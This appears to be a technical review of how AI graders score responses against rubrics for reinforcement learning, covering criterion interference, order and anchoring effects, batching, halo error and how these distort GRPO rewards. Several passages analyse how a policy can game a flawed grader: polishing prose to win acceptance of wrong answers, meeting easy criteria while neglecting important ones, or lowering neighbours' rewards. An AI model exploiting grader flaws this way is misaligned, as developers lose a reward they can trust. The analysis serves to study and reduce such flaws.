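The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four graders. HealthBench uses yes-or-no verdicts, while ResearchQA, a collection of scientific questions, uses a five-step scale. "Full match" is the share of responses for which every verdict stayed the same.

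| Operation | HealthBench: verdicts unchanged | HealthBench: full match | ResearchQA: verdicts unchanged | ResearchQA: full match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Reordering | 90.0% | 42% | 74.0% | 22% |
| Noise injection | 89.2% | 42% | 72.6% | 20% |

For expansion on HealthBench, 88.7% of individual verdicts stayed the same but 36% of responses matched fully, because a single changed verdict prevents a full match. If verdicts changed independently at this rate, about 30% of responses with ten criteria, the most the test allowed, would match fully (0.887¹⁰). The interference therefore seems to be spread thinly across many responses rather than concentrated in a few.

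Random variation does not explain the result, because all four graders gave the same answer at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation. If that figure refers to single verdicts, all ten criteria would still match in about 82% of repeats. However, the 36% is imprecise because it represents about 18 of the 50 conversations in the test set, which is a tenth of the full 500.

Reordering changed almost as many verdicts as expansion did, so part of the effect of a full rubric may be an order effect. Order cannot explain all of it, because noise injection changed about 11% of the HealthBench verdicts even though it adds the unrelated criteria at the end of the list and leaves the original ones in their places.

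On HealthBench, adding a single criterion caused most of the interference. Qwen3-32B's verdicts when it graded criteria together matched its verdicts when it graded them separately 89.5% of the time with two criteria per call and 88.4% with eight. On ResearchQA, interference grew with the number of criteria. The average difference between scores given together and separately rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

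Interference between criteria can also push scores apart, so a test only for halo error, which usually pulls scores together, could miss it. In one example, a user asks for the term for managing ethical issues through policies and programmes, and the response suggests "business ethics management" without citing a source. Qwen3-14B gave the response 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it graded each criterion alone. When it graded them in a joint call that also covered readability, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality.

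A difference between joint and isolated verdicts does not show which is right. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often in isolated grading (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed with it more often in joint grading (77.3% against 72.9%). A developer needs trusted verdicts to tell which method is more accurate for a particular grader, especially before using isolated verdicts as targets in training that reduces interference. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority vote of three stronger models as its reference, and lists the number of criteria per call among the choices that substantially affect verdict quality.

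### Contrast and assimilation in people

People's scores also depend on what they judged just before. Hales and Tokar showed a contrast effect in 1975, when markers gave average essay answers higher grades after a series of poor answers than after a series of good ones.

Simonsohn and Gino (2013) found a similar pattern in more than 9,000 interviews for an MBA programme. Interviewers who had already given high scores that day tended to score the next applicant lower. They seem to have expected each day's applicants to include the usual mix of strong and weak ones, although nothing guaranteed it. Radbruch and Schiprowski later found a contrast effect in interviews for a large German scholarship programme, where candidates did worse if they followed a strong one.

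Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tend to avoid long runs of the same decision. An approval made the next approval less likely, regardless of the merits of the case. The likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end.

Sport also provides evidence of assimilation. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics received higher scores when the previous gymnast had performed well. In a follow-up experiment, judges who believed that both athletes were on the same team moved their scores towards the previous performance, while judges who believed they were on different teams moved their scores away from it. So the direction of the effect can depend on how similar the two pieces of work seem.

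If coaches send out their weaker gymnasts first, neighbouring scores will be similar even if the judges are completely fair, so records from real competitions may not show whether order affected the scores. Random order removes this problem, and a developer can easily arrange it for an AI grader.

### An earlier score in the prompt

An AI grader can see an earlier score, for example, when it assesses a revised answer alongside the record of the previous attempt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how such records affected eight graders, using 20 answers of moderate to good quality and a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4.

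In the baseline condition, the grader's prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. In the main test condition, the prompt also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the answer's quality. The answer was the same in both conditions.

Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores when they saw the record, although two of those drops were smaller than 0.1 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

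This looks like assimilation to a low score, but the grader might instead have inferred from the word "revision" or the attempt number that the answer had problems. The experiment also didn't test whether high earlier scores would have raised the new ones.

Two follow-up tests with GPT-4.1 gave different results. On a creative writing task, changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 had almost no effect on the probability of each new score. On a summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points, as assimilation predicts. A clearer test would repeat the same record with a low score, a high score and an irrelevant number.

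An experiment with labels gives better evidence of assimilation. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories, with and without a record that contained a wrong label. The wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Agreement with that label rose by 7.3 percentage points, nearly the whole 7.8-point loss. If the record had only made the grader's errors more frequent at random, the loss should have been split about evenly between the two wrong categories.

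Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the record prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages, but it did not reduce the drop in scores on the summary. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is more reliable than asking the grader to ignore it.

### Several responses in one context

Developers can save money by putting many responses in one prompt and asking for all the verdicts at once. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested how this affects individual verdicts, using 2,000 social media comments, 2,000 short student answers and 2,000 reviews in batches of 25. Qwen3-4B marked one student's correct answer "correct" when grading it alone, "partial" in two random batches and "correct" in a third.

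For five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving an item to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of the verdicts on comments and student answers. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed 4% to 8%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their verdicts in a new batch. Reviews were much easier to grade, and the five smaller models changed 3% to 4% of their verdicts on them.

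Checking only overall accuracy would have missed most of these changes. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a grader scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Batching changed AUROC by at most 0.033 for the smaller models, because many of the individual changes cancelled out.

To find the cause, they compared each original batch with four altered versions:

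| Altered version | Order of the other items changes | Item's own place changes | Other items change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder only the other items | Yes | No | No |
| Reorder the whole batch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bring in new items around it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Form a new random batch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Let $F$ be the share of verdicts that change in an altered version. The average effect of which items share the batch is then

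$$F_{\text{new batch}} - F_{\text{whole batch reordered}}$$

Both versions change the order and the item's position, so the subtraction removes those influences. The order of the other items accounted for 62% to 80% of the changed verdicts on comments and student answers, while the choice of items accounted for at most 14%. Reordering the other items changed 4% of verdicts on the first item in a batch, compared with 10% to 12% at the later positions tested.

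Xie and Alanwar also stopped the models partway through their answers and edited the text before the next verdict. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed between 7% and 23% of the next verdicts. Keeping the earlier verdicts but replacing the texts of the other items changed between 9% and 26%. Hiding earlier verdicts would therefore not make the verdicts independent, because the texts of the other items also affect them.

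Repeating the grading and taking a majority vote does not fully remove the effects of batching. More than half of the changes between batches remained after a vote over nine orders of the same batch. A vote over 15 different batches still disagreed with isolated grading on 8% to 18% of items. Where the vote and isolated grading disagreed, the vote matched the human label more often than not in 4 of the 10 combinations of model and task.

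These results don't show whether earlier items cause contrast or assimilation. Li and Ding found contrast when three commercial models each judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches, accepting or rejecting them one after another. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

Part of this gap could arise without any bias, because once a good proposal has appeared, the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this effect can account for at most 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points. The observed gap was 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9), so the effect is too small to explain all of it.

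Li and Ding handled the problem with a statistical model that estimates the quality of each proposal:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_v + \beta\, y_{\text{prev}} + \gamma\, f + u_t$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the grader accepts proposal $v$, and $\theta_v$ is the proposal's quality. The indicator $y_{\text{prev}}$ is 1 if the grader accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, so a negative $\beta$ means contrast and a positive $\beta$ means assimilation. The indicator $f$ is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest, and $u_t$ is the grader's general leniency in batch $t$.

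The estimate of $\beta$ was negative for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, Li and Ding extended the statistical model to cover the previous three verdicts. All three earlier verdicts had a negative effect on Claude's next verdict.

Leniency also varied between batches of the same 30 proposals. For GPT-5.4-mini, the variance of $u_t$ was 1.173, a standard deviation of about 1.08. A proposal with a 68% chance of acceptance in a typical batch would have a 42% chance in a batch that is one standard deviation stricter and an 86% chance in one that is one standard deviation more lenient. Scores from different batches are therefore not directly comparable.

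*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied conversations where a grader judges one item per turn. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals after 5 to 50 turns with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. These earlier answers shifted the probability of a particular verdict by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large for items the model was already unsure about.

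The direction of this effect is unclear. Temkit describes it as a shift towards the earlier answers, which would be assimilation, but the paper's formula gives negative values to shifts away from them, and the reported average is negative. The study is therefore better evidence that earlier answers have an effect than of the direction of that effect.

None of these three experiments used several responses to the same prompt from a policy in training. Such responses are easier to compare than unrelated comments or proposals, so the effects could differ. A developer who grades all the responses to a prompt in one call should run the tests on real groups of responses.

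### Fatigue, memory and quotas

Some causes of order effects in human graders don't apply to a language model that grades each response in a fresh call. Fatigue may be one such cause. An analysis of more than 30 million grades at the University of Michigan found that students whose work came later in the grading order received lower marks. A language model does not tire between calls, because its parameters stay the same.

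Putting many responses in one context could cause something like fatigue if the model handles long text less well. The evidence is mixed. Temkit found the same shift after 5 earlier turns as after 50. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, grading in batches of five changed 9% to 16% of verdicts compared with grading each response alone, and batches of fifty changed 12% to 23%.

Human and AI graders differ more clearly in memory. A human marker cannot choose to forget the last essay, but a model has no record of it in a fresh call. If the responses are graded in a shared context, the model has access to everything earlier in that context, including the exact wording of previous responses and its own verdicts.

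Quotas also depend on memory. An interviewer who has recommended four applicants in a row may hesitate to recommend a fifth, but a grader that sees one response at a time has no record of how many it has passed. In a shared context it does have that record, and a quota or a tendency to avoid long runs would produce the contrast that Li and Ding found. Their experiment does not show whether the models follow any such rule.

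A fresh call also keeps the grader from making comparisons that can be useful. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, the four larger models gave many harmful comments the same score when they graded them one at a time. When they graded in batches, they separated the comments better, and AUROC rose by 0.011 to 0.057. On the student answers, the change in AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.021 to a gain of 0.035.

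## How grading errors change what the policy is rewarded for

GRPO compares the responses in a prompt group with one another, so a grading error affects what the policy learns only if it changes the differences between the responses' rewards. A simple model of a criterion score shows which errors do this. The model's results depend on its assumptions and show the direction of an effect, but not its size in a real training run.

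### A model of a criterion score

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that response $i$ gets on criterion $j$:

$$s_{ij} = c + q_{ij} + h\,g_i + e_{ij}$$

- $c$ is the grader's severity constant, which is negative for a severe grader and positive for a lenient one.
- $q_{ij}$ is the true quality of the response on that criterion.
- $g_i$ is the grader's general impression of the response, and $h$ is the share of it that leaks into each score.
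- $e_{ij}$ is random noise.

If the criterion weights $w_j$ add up to 1, the reward is

$$r_i = c + \sum_j w_j q_{ij} + h\,g_i + \sum_j w_j e_{ij}$$

Subtracting the group mean gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \sum_j w_j (q_{ij} - \bar q_j) + h\,(g_i - \bar g) + \sum_j w_j (e_{ij} - \bar e_j)$$

The severity constant cancels out. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the remaining terms are the difference in quality that the developer wants to reward, halo error, and noise.

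### Constant severity cancels

Under the model, severity does no harm if it is the same for every response to a prompt. The four answers about the baby's fever had rewards of 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2. A grader that takes 0.3 off each would give 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.5. The mean also falls by 0.3, so all four advantages stay the same. This holds even if the grader is harsher on some criteria than on others, as long as the amount it takes off each criterion is the same for every response, because the weighted sum of those amounts is then the same too.

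In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) prove that any shift or stretch of a whole group's rewards cancels in this way if the denominator has no added constant.

The same rule limits what a developer can achieve by adjusting rewards prompt by prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) added a bonus that grows with the rubric's length, to give demanding prompts more influence on training. GRPO would cancel such a bonus if it multiplied every reward in a group equally, so the bonus can work only by changing the relative differences between responses.

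Errors that a whole group shares cancel in the same way. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied rule-based programs that check answers to mathematics problems. In groups of eight answers, the programs' errors had a correlation of 0.53, although some of this may reflect differences in difficulty between problems. If a program rejects eight correct answers because they all use a notation it cannot read, the error favours none of them, but the policy learns nothing from that group's rewards.

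### When severity still matters

A grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts in effect compares an underlying score with a pass mark. Severity then changes how many responses pass, and this change does not cancel. Suppose each of $G$ responses has the same independent chance $p$ of passing a single criterion. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance that all the verdicts match, which leaves the group without a learning signal:

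$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For eight responses, the formula gives:

| Pass rate | Chance of no learning signal (derived) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems, using the rates at which Llama 3.1 8B solved them. With eight answers per problem, 44% of groups would give no signal, and with 64 answers 17% still would. For 11% of the problems, the model had succeeded every time or never, so more answers would probably not help.

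Changing the grader can move a criterion from the top of the table towards the bottom. On the Rasch scale, Sunkavalli estimated a severity of −0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If these values also applied to a yes-or-no criterion that a grader with zero severity would pass half the time, Llama would pass 59% of responses and Claude 9%. The chance of no signal would be about 2% with Llama and 48% with Claude for the same responses.

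With a long rubric, a group of responses is less likely to provide no training signal at all. If a rubric has ten independent criteria, each with a pass rate of 0.95, the responses would get identical verdicts on all ten in only about 2% of groups. But a criterion still doesn't help distinguish the responses in a group if they all get the same verdict on it. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the dataset and the policy.

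When a grader gives every response the same score on one criterion, the remaining criteria determine the advantages. Suppose a lenient grader passes all eight responses on a 5-point criterion about dangerous advice, although two should fail. If the scores differ only on a 1-point formatting criterion, formatting determines the whole advantage. The policy then gets a full-sized update towards better formatting and none towards safer advice.

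The format of the scale can also move scores across a pass mark. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that one grader's humour ratings fell by 7.6 percentage points on a seven-level scale, while its relevance ratings rose by 5.9 points on a three-level one. Its rankings hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.96). A reward that uses the raw scores would therefore lose little, but one that counts scores above a fixed mark could change a lot.

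The ends of a scale cause a similar loss. Suppose three responses deserve 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A grader that is too lenient by 2 points gives all of them a 5, which erases their differences. A grader that is too severe by 2 points gives them 1, 2 and 3, which preserves the differences, but it would give a 1 to all three of a set that deserved 1, 2 and 3. In the model, severity is therefore more likely to erase differences early in training, when responses are weak, and leniency is more likely to do so later.

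Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) may have observed such a floor in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*. They had three models score travel plans for groups, along with rewritten versions of each plan. For plans that served eight people, the variance between versions was 1.10 for medium and good plans but 0.25 for poor ones, whose scores clustered near the bottom of the scale. Low variance between repeated gradings can thus occur because scores are near the limit of the scale, not because the grader is reliable.

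An offset that varies with quality can change the balance between criteria. Suppose the grader multiplies true quality on criterion $j$ by $b_j$, where a value below 1 compresses the scale. In the model, the criterion's weight in the reward changes from $w_j$ to $w_j b_j$. The balance stays the same if $b_j$ is equal for every criterion. But if the grader compresses accuracy to half its range and leaves style unchanged, accuracy gets only half its rubric weight while style keeps its full weight.

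The grader in *Presentation Sensitivity* spread its humour scores 0.58 times as widely as people did, and its relevance scores 1.10 times as widely. Suppose a rubric weighted the two criteria equally, and the grader differed from people only by stretching or compressing their scores. A one-point improvement in relevance, as people score it, would then raise the reward 1.9 times as much as a one-point improvement in humour. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different datasets and include noise.

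Severity also matters if different graders, or different versions of one grader, score the responses in a single group. Suppose eight responses are equally good and two graders score four each. The four responses scored by the more lenient grader get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, however small the difference in severity. If the responses differ in quality, the effect is smaller but still adds noise. The 133-point gap between two versions of Claude Sonnet in Sunkavalli's study would be 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each version scored half of a group, the gap would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07 to the rewards.

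Not all graders differ this much. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the average scores of six graders were all within 0.012 of the panel's average, and the choice of grader explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7% in Sunkavalli's study. The six graders came from only two model families, each at three levels of reasoning effort, so closer agreement is unsurprising. A developer can avoid the problem by sending every response in a prompt group to the same version of the same grader.

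### Halo does not cancel

The halo term differs from response to response, so it stays in the advantage. Suppose a medical rubric has four criteria (accuracy, completeness, safety and style), each with a weight of 0.25. Style impresses the grader, and half of each style point leaks into the other three scores. The effective weight of a quality is the amount by which the reward rises when that quality improves by one point and nothing else changes. For style, the model gives

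$$0.25 + 3 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

The other criteria each still have an effective weight of 0.25. Style therefore counts 2.5 times as much as accuracy, although the two have equal weight in the rubric.

The table applies this to two invented responses. The leak is half the distance between each response's style score and an average style score of 3.

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Style | Reward |
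|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true quality | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |
| A, with halo error | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.38 |
| B, true quality | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| B, with halo error | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.88 |

Response A is better, but B gets the higher reward. The policy can now raise its reward by 0.125 by giving up two points of accuracy (−0.50) for one point of style (+0.625).

The distortion is worse if the impression replaces half of the true quality instead of adding to it. Style still has an effective weight of 0.625, but the weight of each other criterion falls to 0.125, so style counts five times as much as each of them.

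How much halo error harms the policy depends on what shapes the grader's overall impression. If the impression is a plain average of the four qualities and the criteria have equal weights, every effective weight rises by the same factor. GRPO cancels that factor, so this kind of halo error doesn't harm the policy, even though it makes the individual scores less informative.

When the criteria have unequal weights, a halo effect makes their effective weights more even than the developer intended. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and three other criteria have 0.1 each. If the grader adds half of the unweighted average of the four scores to each score, the effective weights become 0.825 for accuracy and 0.225 for each of the others. Accuracy then counts about 3.7 times as much as each other criterion, instead of 7 times.

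The impression may also depend on a feature the rubric never mentions, such as length or a confident tone. In the model, that feature has an effective weight of $h$ instead of zero. Changing the rubric's weights cannot remove this effect, because the impression affects every criterion score.

### Why noise does less lasting damage

Random errors in different criteria partly cancel when code adds up the scores. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that, with equal weights, the variance of independent noise is inversely proportional to the number of criteria. The standard deviation of the noise with sixteen criteria is therefore a quarter of what it is with one. The halo term in the model stays the same size however many criteria there are.

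Noise can still give a response the wrong advantage. If $R$ is the variance of the true differences in reward divided by the variance of the noise, and the noise is independent and normally distributed, Zheng and colleagues derive

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{R}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

This is the chance that a response whose true score is one standard deviation from the group mean gets an advantage with the right sign. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight responses, the chance is 86% if the noise has the same standard deviation as the true scores, and 70% if its standard deviation is twice as large.

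Random grading errors favour different kinds of response on different prompts, so over many prompts the policy still moves towards better responses, only more slowly. Halo error favours the same kind of response each time, so more training data does not average it out. Random error may also be the smaller problem for a strong grader. When Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for each verdict three times, individual verdicts differed from the majority only 1.27% of the time.

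Theories of noisy grading can underestimate the harm from halo effects. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that GRPO moves towards correct solutions whenever the grader accepts a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones. The theorem describes the grader only by these two shares. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers, 60% of incorrect answers in polished prose and 10% of incorrect answers in plain prose. This grader meets the theorem's condition, but a policy that cannot yet solve the problem can raise its acceptance rate from 10% to 60% just by polishing its prose.

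### A true correlation can stop holding

True halo, the correlation between qualities that really go together, does not distort the reward. In the model, each effective weight is still 0.25, and a response that improves only its style gains exactly the reward the rubric assigns to that improvement. Whether to give two closely related criteria full weight is a separate question.

However, a true correlation can hide halo error. Suppose the four qualities vary equally, and take the grader that leaks half of each style point into the other scores. The table shows how closely its rewards would follow the intended ones as the relationship between the true qualities changes:

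| True relationship between the four qualities | Correlation of actual and intended reward (derived) |
|---|---|
| Every pair correlates at 0.6 | 0.98 |
| All are unrelated | 0.90 |
| Style correlates at −0.5 with each of the others, which are unrelated to one another | 0.19 |

Good qualities may go together in responses from the untrained policy, as in the top row, so the grader would look excellent on an anchor set. Training rewards style above everything else, so the policy may begin to put its effort or limited space into style rather than the other qualities. Its responses would then move towards the bottom row, where the same grader is nearly useless.

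A policy can break a correlation even when every score is accurate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum gives the same reward for meeting a criterion however hard it is to meet, so a policy can meet the easy criteria and neglect the one that matters. If the easy criteria once correlated with real quality, they may stop doing so. This would fit the pattern that *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes, in which the rubric reward keeps rising while quality first improves and then declines.

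### What order adds

In joint grading, a criterion's position in the rubric may add an offset to its score. If the order is the same for every response and the offset is constant, it acts like severity and cancels. In practice it cancels only partly, because an offset cannot raise a score that is already at the top of the scale, and the offset may be larger for borderline responses.

A fixed order can also change the effective weights. Suppose half of each score is added to the next, as might happen when a grader anchors on the score it has just written. With four equally weighted criteria, the effective weights from first to last are then 0.47, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.25. The first criterion has almost twice the influence of the last, and because the order never changes, every update has the same bias.

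Changing the order of the criteria from one response to the next turns a constant offset into noise within the group. Suppose two criteria have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and whichever comes first gains 0.3 points. A response gains 0.24 points when the criterion weighted 0.8 comes first and 0.06 when the other does, so two identical responses can differ by 0.18. If the weights were equal and every criterion gained the same bonus from coming first, the total would not depend on the order, but Xu and colleagues found that the effect of position differs from criterion to criterion. A developer can vary the order without adding this noise to the comparison by using one order for all the responses in a group and another for the next prompt.

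Carry-over makes a response's reward depend on its neighbours in the prompt. If contrast takes 0.1 off any response that follows an excellent one, two equally good responses can get different rewards because only one of them follows an excellent response. If the grader instead compares each response equally with all the others in the group, contrast only scales up the differences between their scores, and GRPO removes that scaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

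*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained with a grader that ranks all of a prompt's responses in one call. Across repeated gradings of 500 prompts, the rewards from this grader varied less than those from separate calls. This is evidence of less random noise, but it does not rule out carry-over, because repeating a call with the responses in the same order would also reproduce any carry-over.

Carry-over can also reward a response for lowering the rewards of others in its group. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse rewards that depend on the whole group, such as diversity bonuses. They prove that the expected update follows a response's own reward minus $1/(G-1)$ times its total effect on the rewards of the other responses, where $G$ is the group size.

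The proof assumes that a reward treats the other responses symmetrically, so it applies to joint grading only if the order of the responses is random. The incentive to lower a neighbour's reward is also small in a large group. In a group of eight, lowering one neighbour's reward by 0.1 lowers the group mean by 0.0125, and every other response gains that much before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two, the gain is 0.05.

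### Small differences become large advantages

How much GRPO's division magnifies any of these errors depends on how close together the true rewards are. Suppose a grader mistakenly adds 0.05 to the reward of one response in a group of eight, and that response's true reward equals the group mean. Its advantage should be zero. The table shows what it gets instead:

| Standard deviation of the true rewards | Advantage caused by the error (derived) |
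|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.02 | 1.69 |
| 0 | 2.65 |

In the bottom row, all eight responses are equally good, so the error is the only difference between them. An error of 0.001 would have the same effect. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that when one reward is slightly above seven equal ones, the favoured response gets the same advantage as a lone success among seven failures. The paper gives this advantage as 2.47 because it divides by one less than the number of responses when computing the standard deviation.

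According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the smallest possible random error in a prompt's policy update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the variance doubles this minimum error. Prompts whose responses receive nearly equal rewards therefore produce the least reliable updates, and such prompts may become more common as training makes the responses more alike.

Systematic errors also remain after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how a grader can pass on a hidden trait through scores alone. The trait accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the graders' total effect on the policy. GRPO preserves the relative pattern of scores within each group, so a grader that slightly changes which responses score higher can still change the policy.

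A developer can leave out the division and use the difference from the group mean. The error in the table would then contribute 0.044 in every row. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved results when rewards were noisy and could take many values, but made little difference for mathematics problems with reliable right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving out the division does not correct the effective weights, so a grader that overvalues style still does so, but its small preferences no longer produce large updates in groups with close scores.

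## Designing the rubric and the grading call

The developer of a grader has to choose how many criteria to put in one call, what kind of scale to use, how to word and order the criteria, and what else to show the grader. Psychologists tested most of these choices on human rating forms decades ago. Changing the form usually improved ratings less than the psychologists had hoped, and several studies of AI graders have had similar results.

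### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

A 1980 review of research on performance ratings by Frank Landy and James Farr found little difference between scoring every employee on one trait before starting the next and completing one employee's form at a time, though few experiments had compared the two. Handbooks on rating used to advise managers to score one trait at a time, and the psychologist J. P. Guilford recommended this in the 1950s as a way to reduce halo.

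One likely reason is that managers remember the people they rate. A manager who admires Ana's reports still admires them when her name comes up again under punctuality. Longer gaps between criteria may help, which would fit the lower correlations among Kim's experienced teachers, who waited at least a week before scoring the next one.

In a fresh call, an AI grader has no access to its earlier scores. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the effect of this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Three graders judged 1,021 essays, answers and dialogues from nine collections with human labels, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. Each setup produced about 5,000 verdicts.

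| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differ between separate and joint calls | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differ when the same joint call is repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Accuracy of joint calls minus separate calls, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Cost of separate calls relative to joint calls | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

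The choice between joint and separate grading changed more verdicts than repeating the call did, and it changed many, but it hardly changed how many were right. Joint grading was more accurate in 13 of the 27 combinations of grader and collection, less accurate in 11 and equal in 3. Only two differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Luna and Gemini were each about 6 points more accurate with joint grading on essays by language learners.

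Part of that gain may come from less severe grading. All three graders scored the essays lower than the human raters did, and joint grading reduced Luna's average gap from 1.28 levels to 1.05. Under joint grading, Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. The two sets of runs were also eight days apart, so a model update could have contributed.

Two other studies also found that the effect on accuracy is small. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) had three models score 141 literature reviews on nine criteria. The models scored all nine in one joint prompt, one at a time in a continuing conversation, or in nine separate prompts. The scores tended to agree more with human assessors' scores when the prompts were separate than when they were joint, but the differences were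 small. The comments changed much more. GPT-4o identified an average of 2.1 problems per comment with the joint prompt and 6.1 with separate prompts, which matters if people will read the feedback.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve graders compare pairs of responses on five criteria in seven languages. When the graders gave only verdicts, judging each criterion in a separate call made little difference to their agreement with people. When they had to write a reason before each verdict, separate calls lowered that agreement for all twelve. Giving a grader more room to explain its verdicts therefore may not improve them.

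### Why less halo need not mean more accuracy

A simple model can reconcile these results with Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls halved residual halo. Suppose the error in each criterion score has two parts: a mistaken impression of the whole response, with variance $a$, and a mistake about that criterion alone, with variance $b$.

In a joint call, the same mistaken impression enters every score. In separate calls, suppose the grader forms a new impression each time, and these impressions are independent. Each score still has an error variance of $a + b$, so no single score becomes more accurate. But the errors no longer correlate, so halo falls. For an equally weighted average of $m$ scores, the error variance is

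$$\text{joint: } a + \frac{b}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \frac{a+b}{m}$$

With five criteria and $a = b = 0.5$, the variance falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the reward becomes more reliable even though the individual scores do not. Rao and Callison-Burch checked verdicts one at a time, which would not reveal this benefit.

Repeating the joint call can achieve the same thing. If its random errors are independent across repeats, the average of five joint calls has an error variance of 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, which is lower than the 0.2 from five separate calls. However, the five joint calls use more tokens because they produce five times as many scores.

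Neither method removes an impression that the response itself creates, for example through polished prose. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this from 25 models that can read images. Each call gave the model a question, an image and two responses, with an instruction to judge "strictly and exclusively" on one criterion.

People had preferred different responses on different criteria for 206 of the open-ended prompts. The most sensitive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose different responses for at least one pair of criteria on which people's choices had differed, but only on 66.5% of these prompts. A grader that chose at random for each criterion would do so on 75% of prompts with three criteria, because it would pick the same response all three times only a quarter of the time. The models thus tended to favour one response across criteria, even though each call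 covered a single criterion.

Xiong and colleagues did not test joint calls, and they kept only pairs of responses on which three strong models did not all agree. Their result therefore shows that a general impression can still influence the grader when criteria are graded in separate calls, but not how much separate calls reduce that influence.

### What separate calls cost

Grading each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as grading them together in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, but cost less than twice as much. Most of the cost came from output tokens, including the grader's reasoning, and a grader produces some of these for every criterion either way. Providers also charge less for recently processed text at the start of a prompt, and every separate call began with the same instructions.

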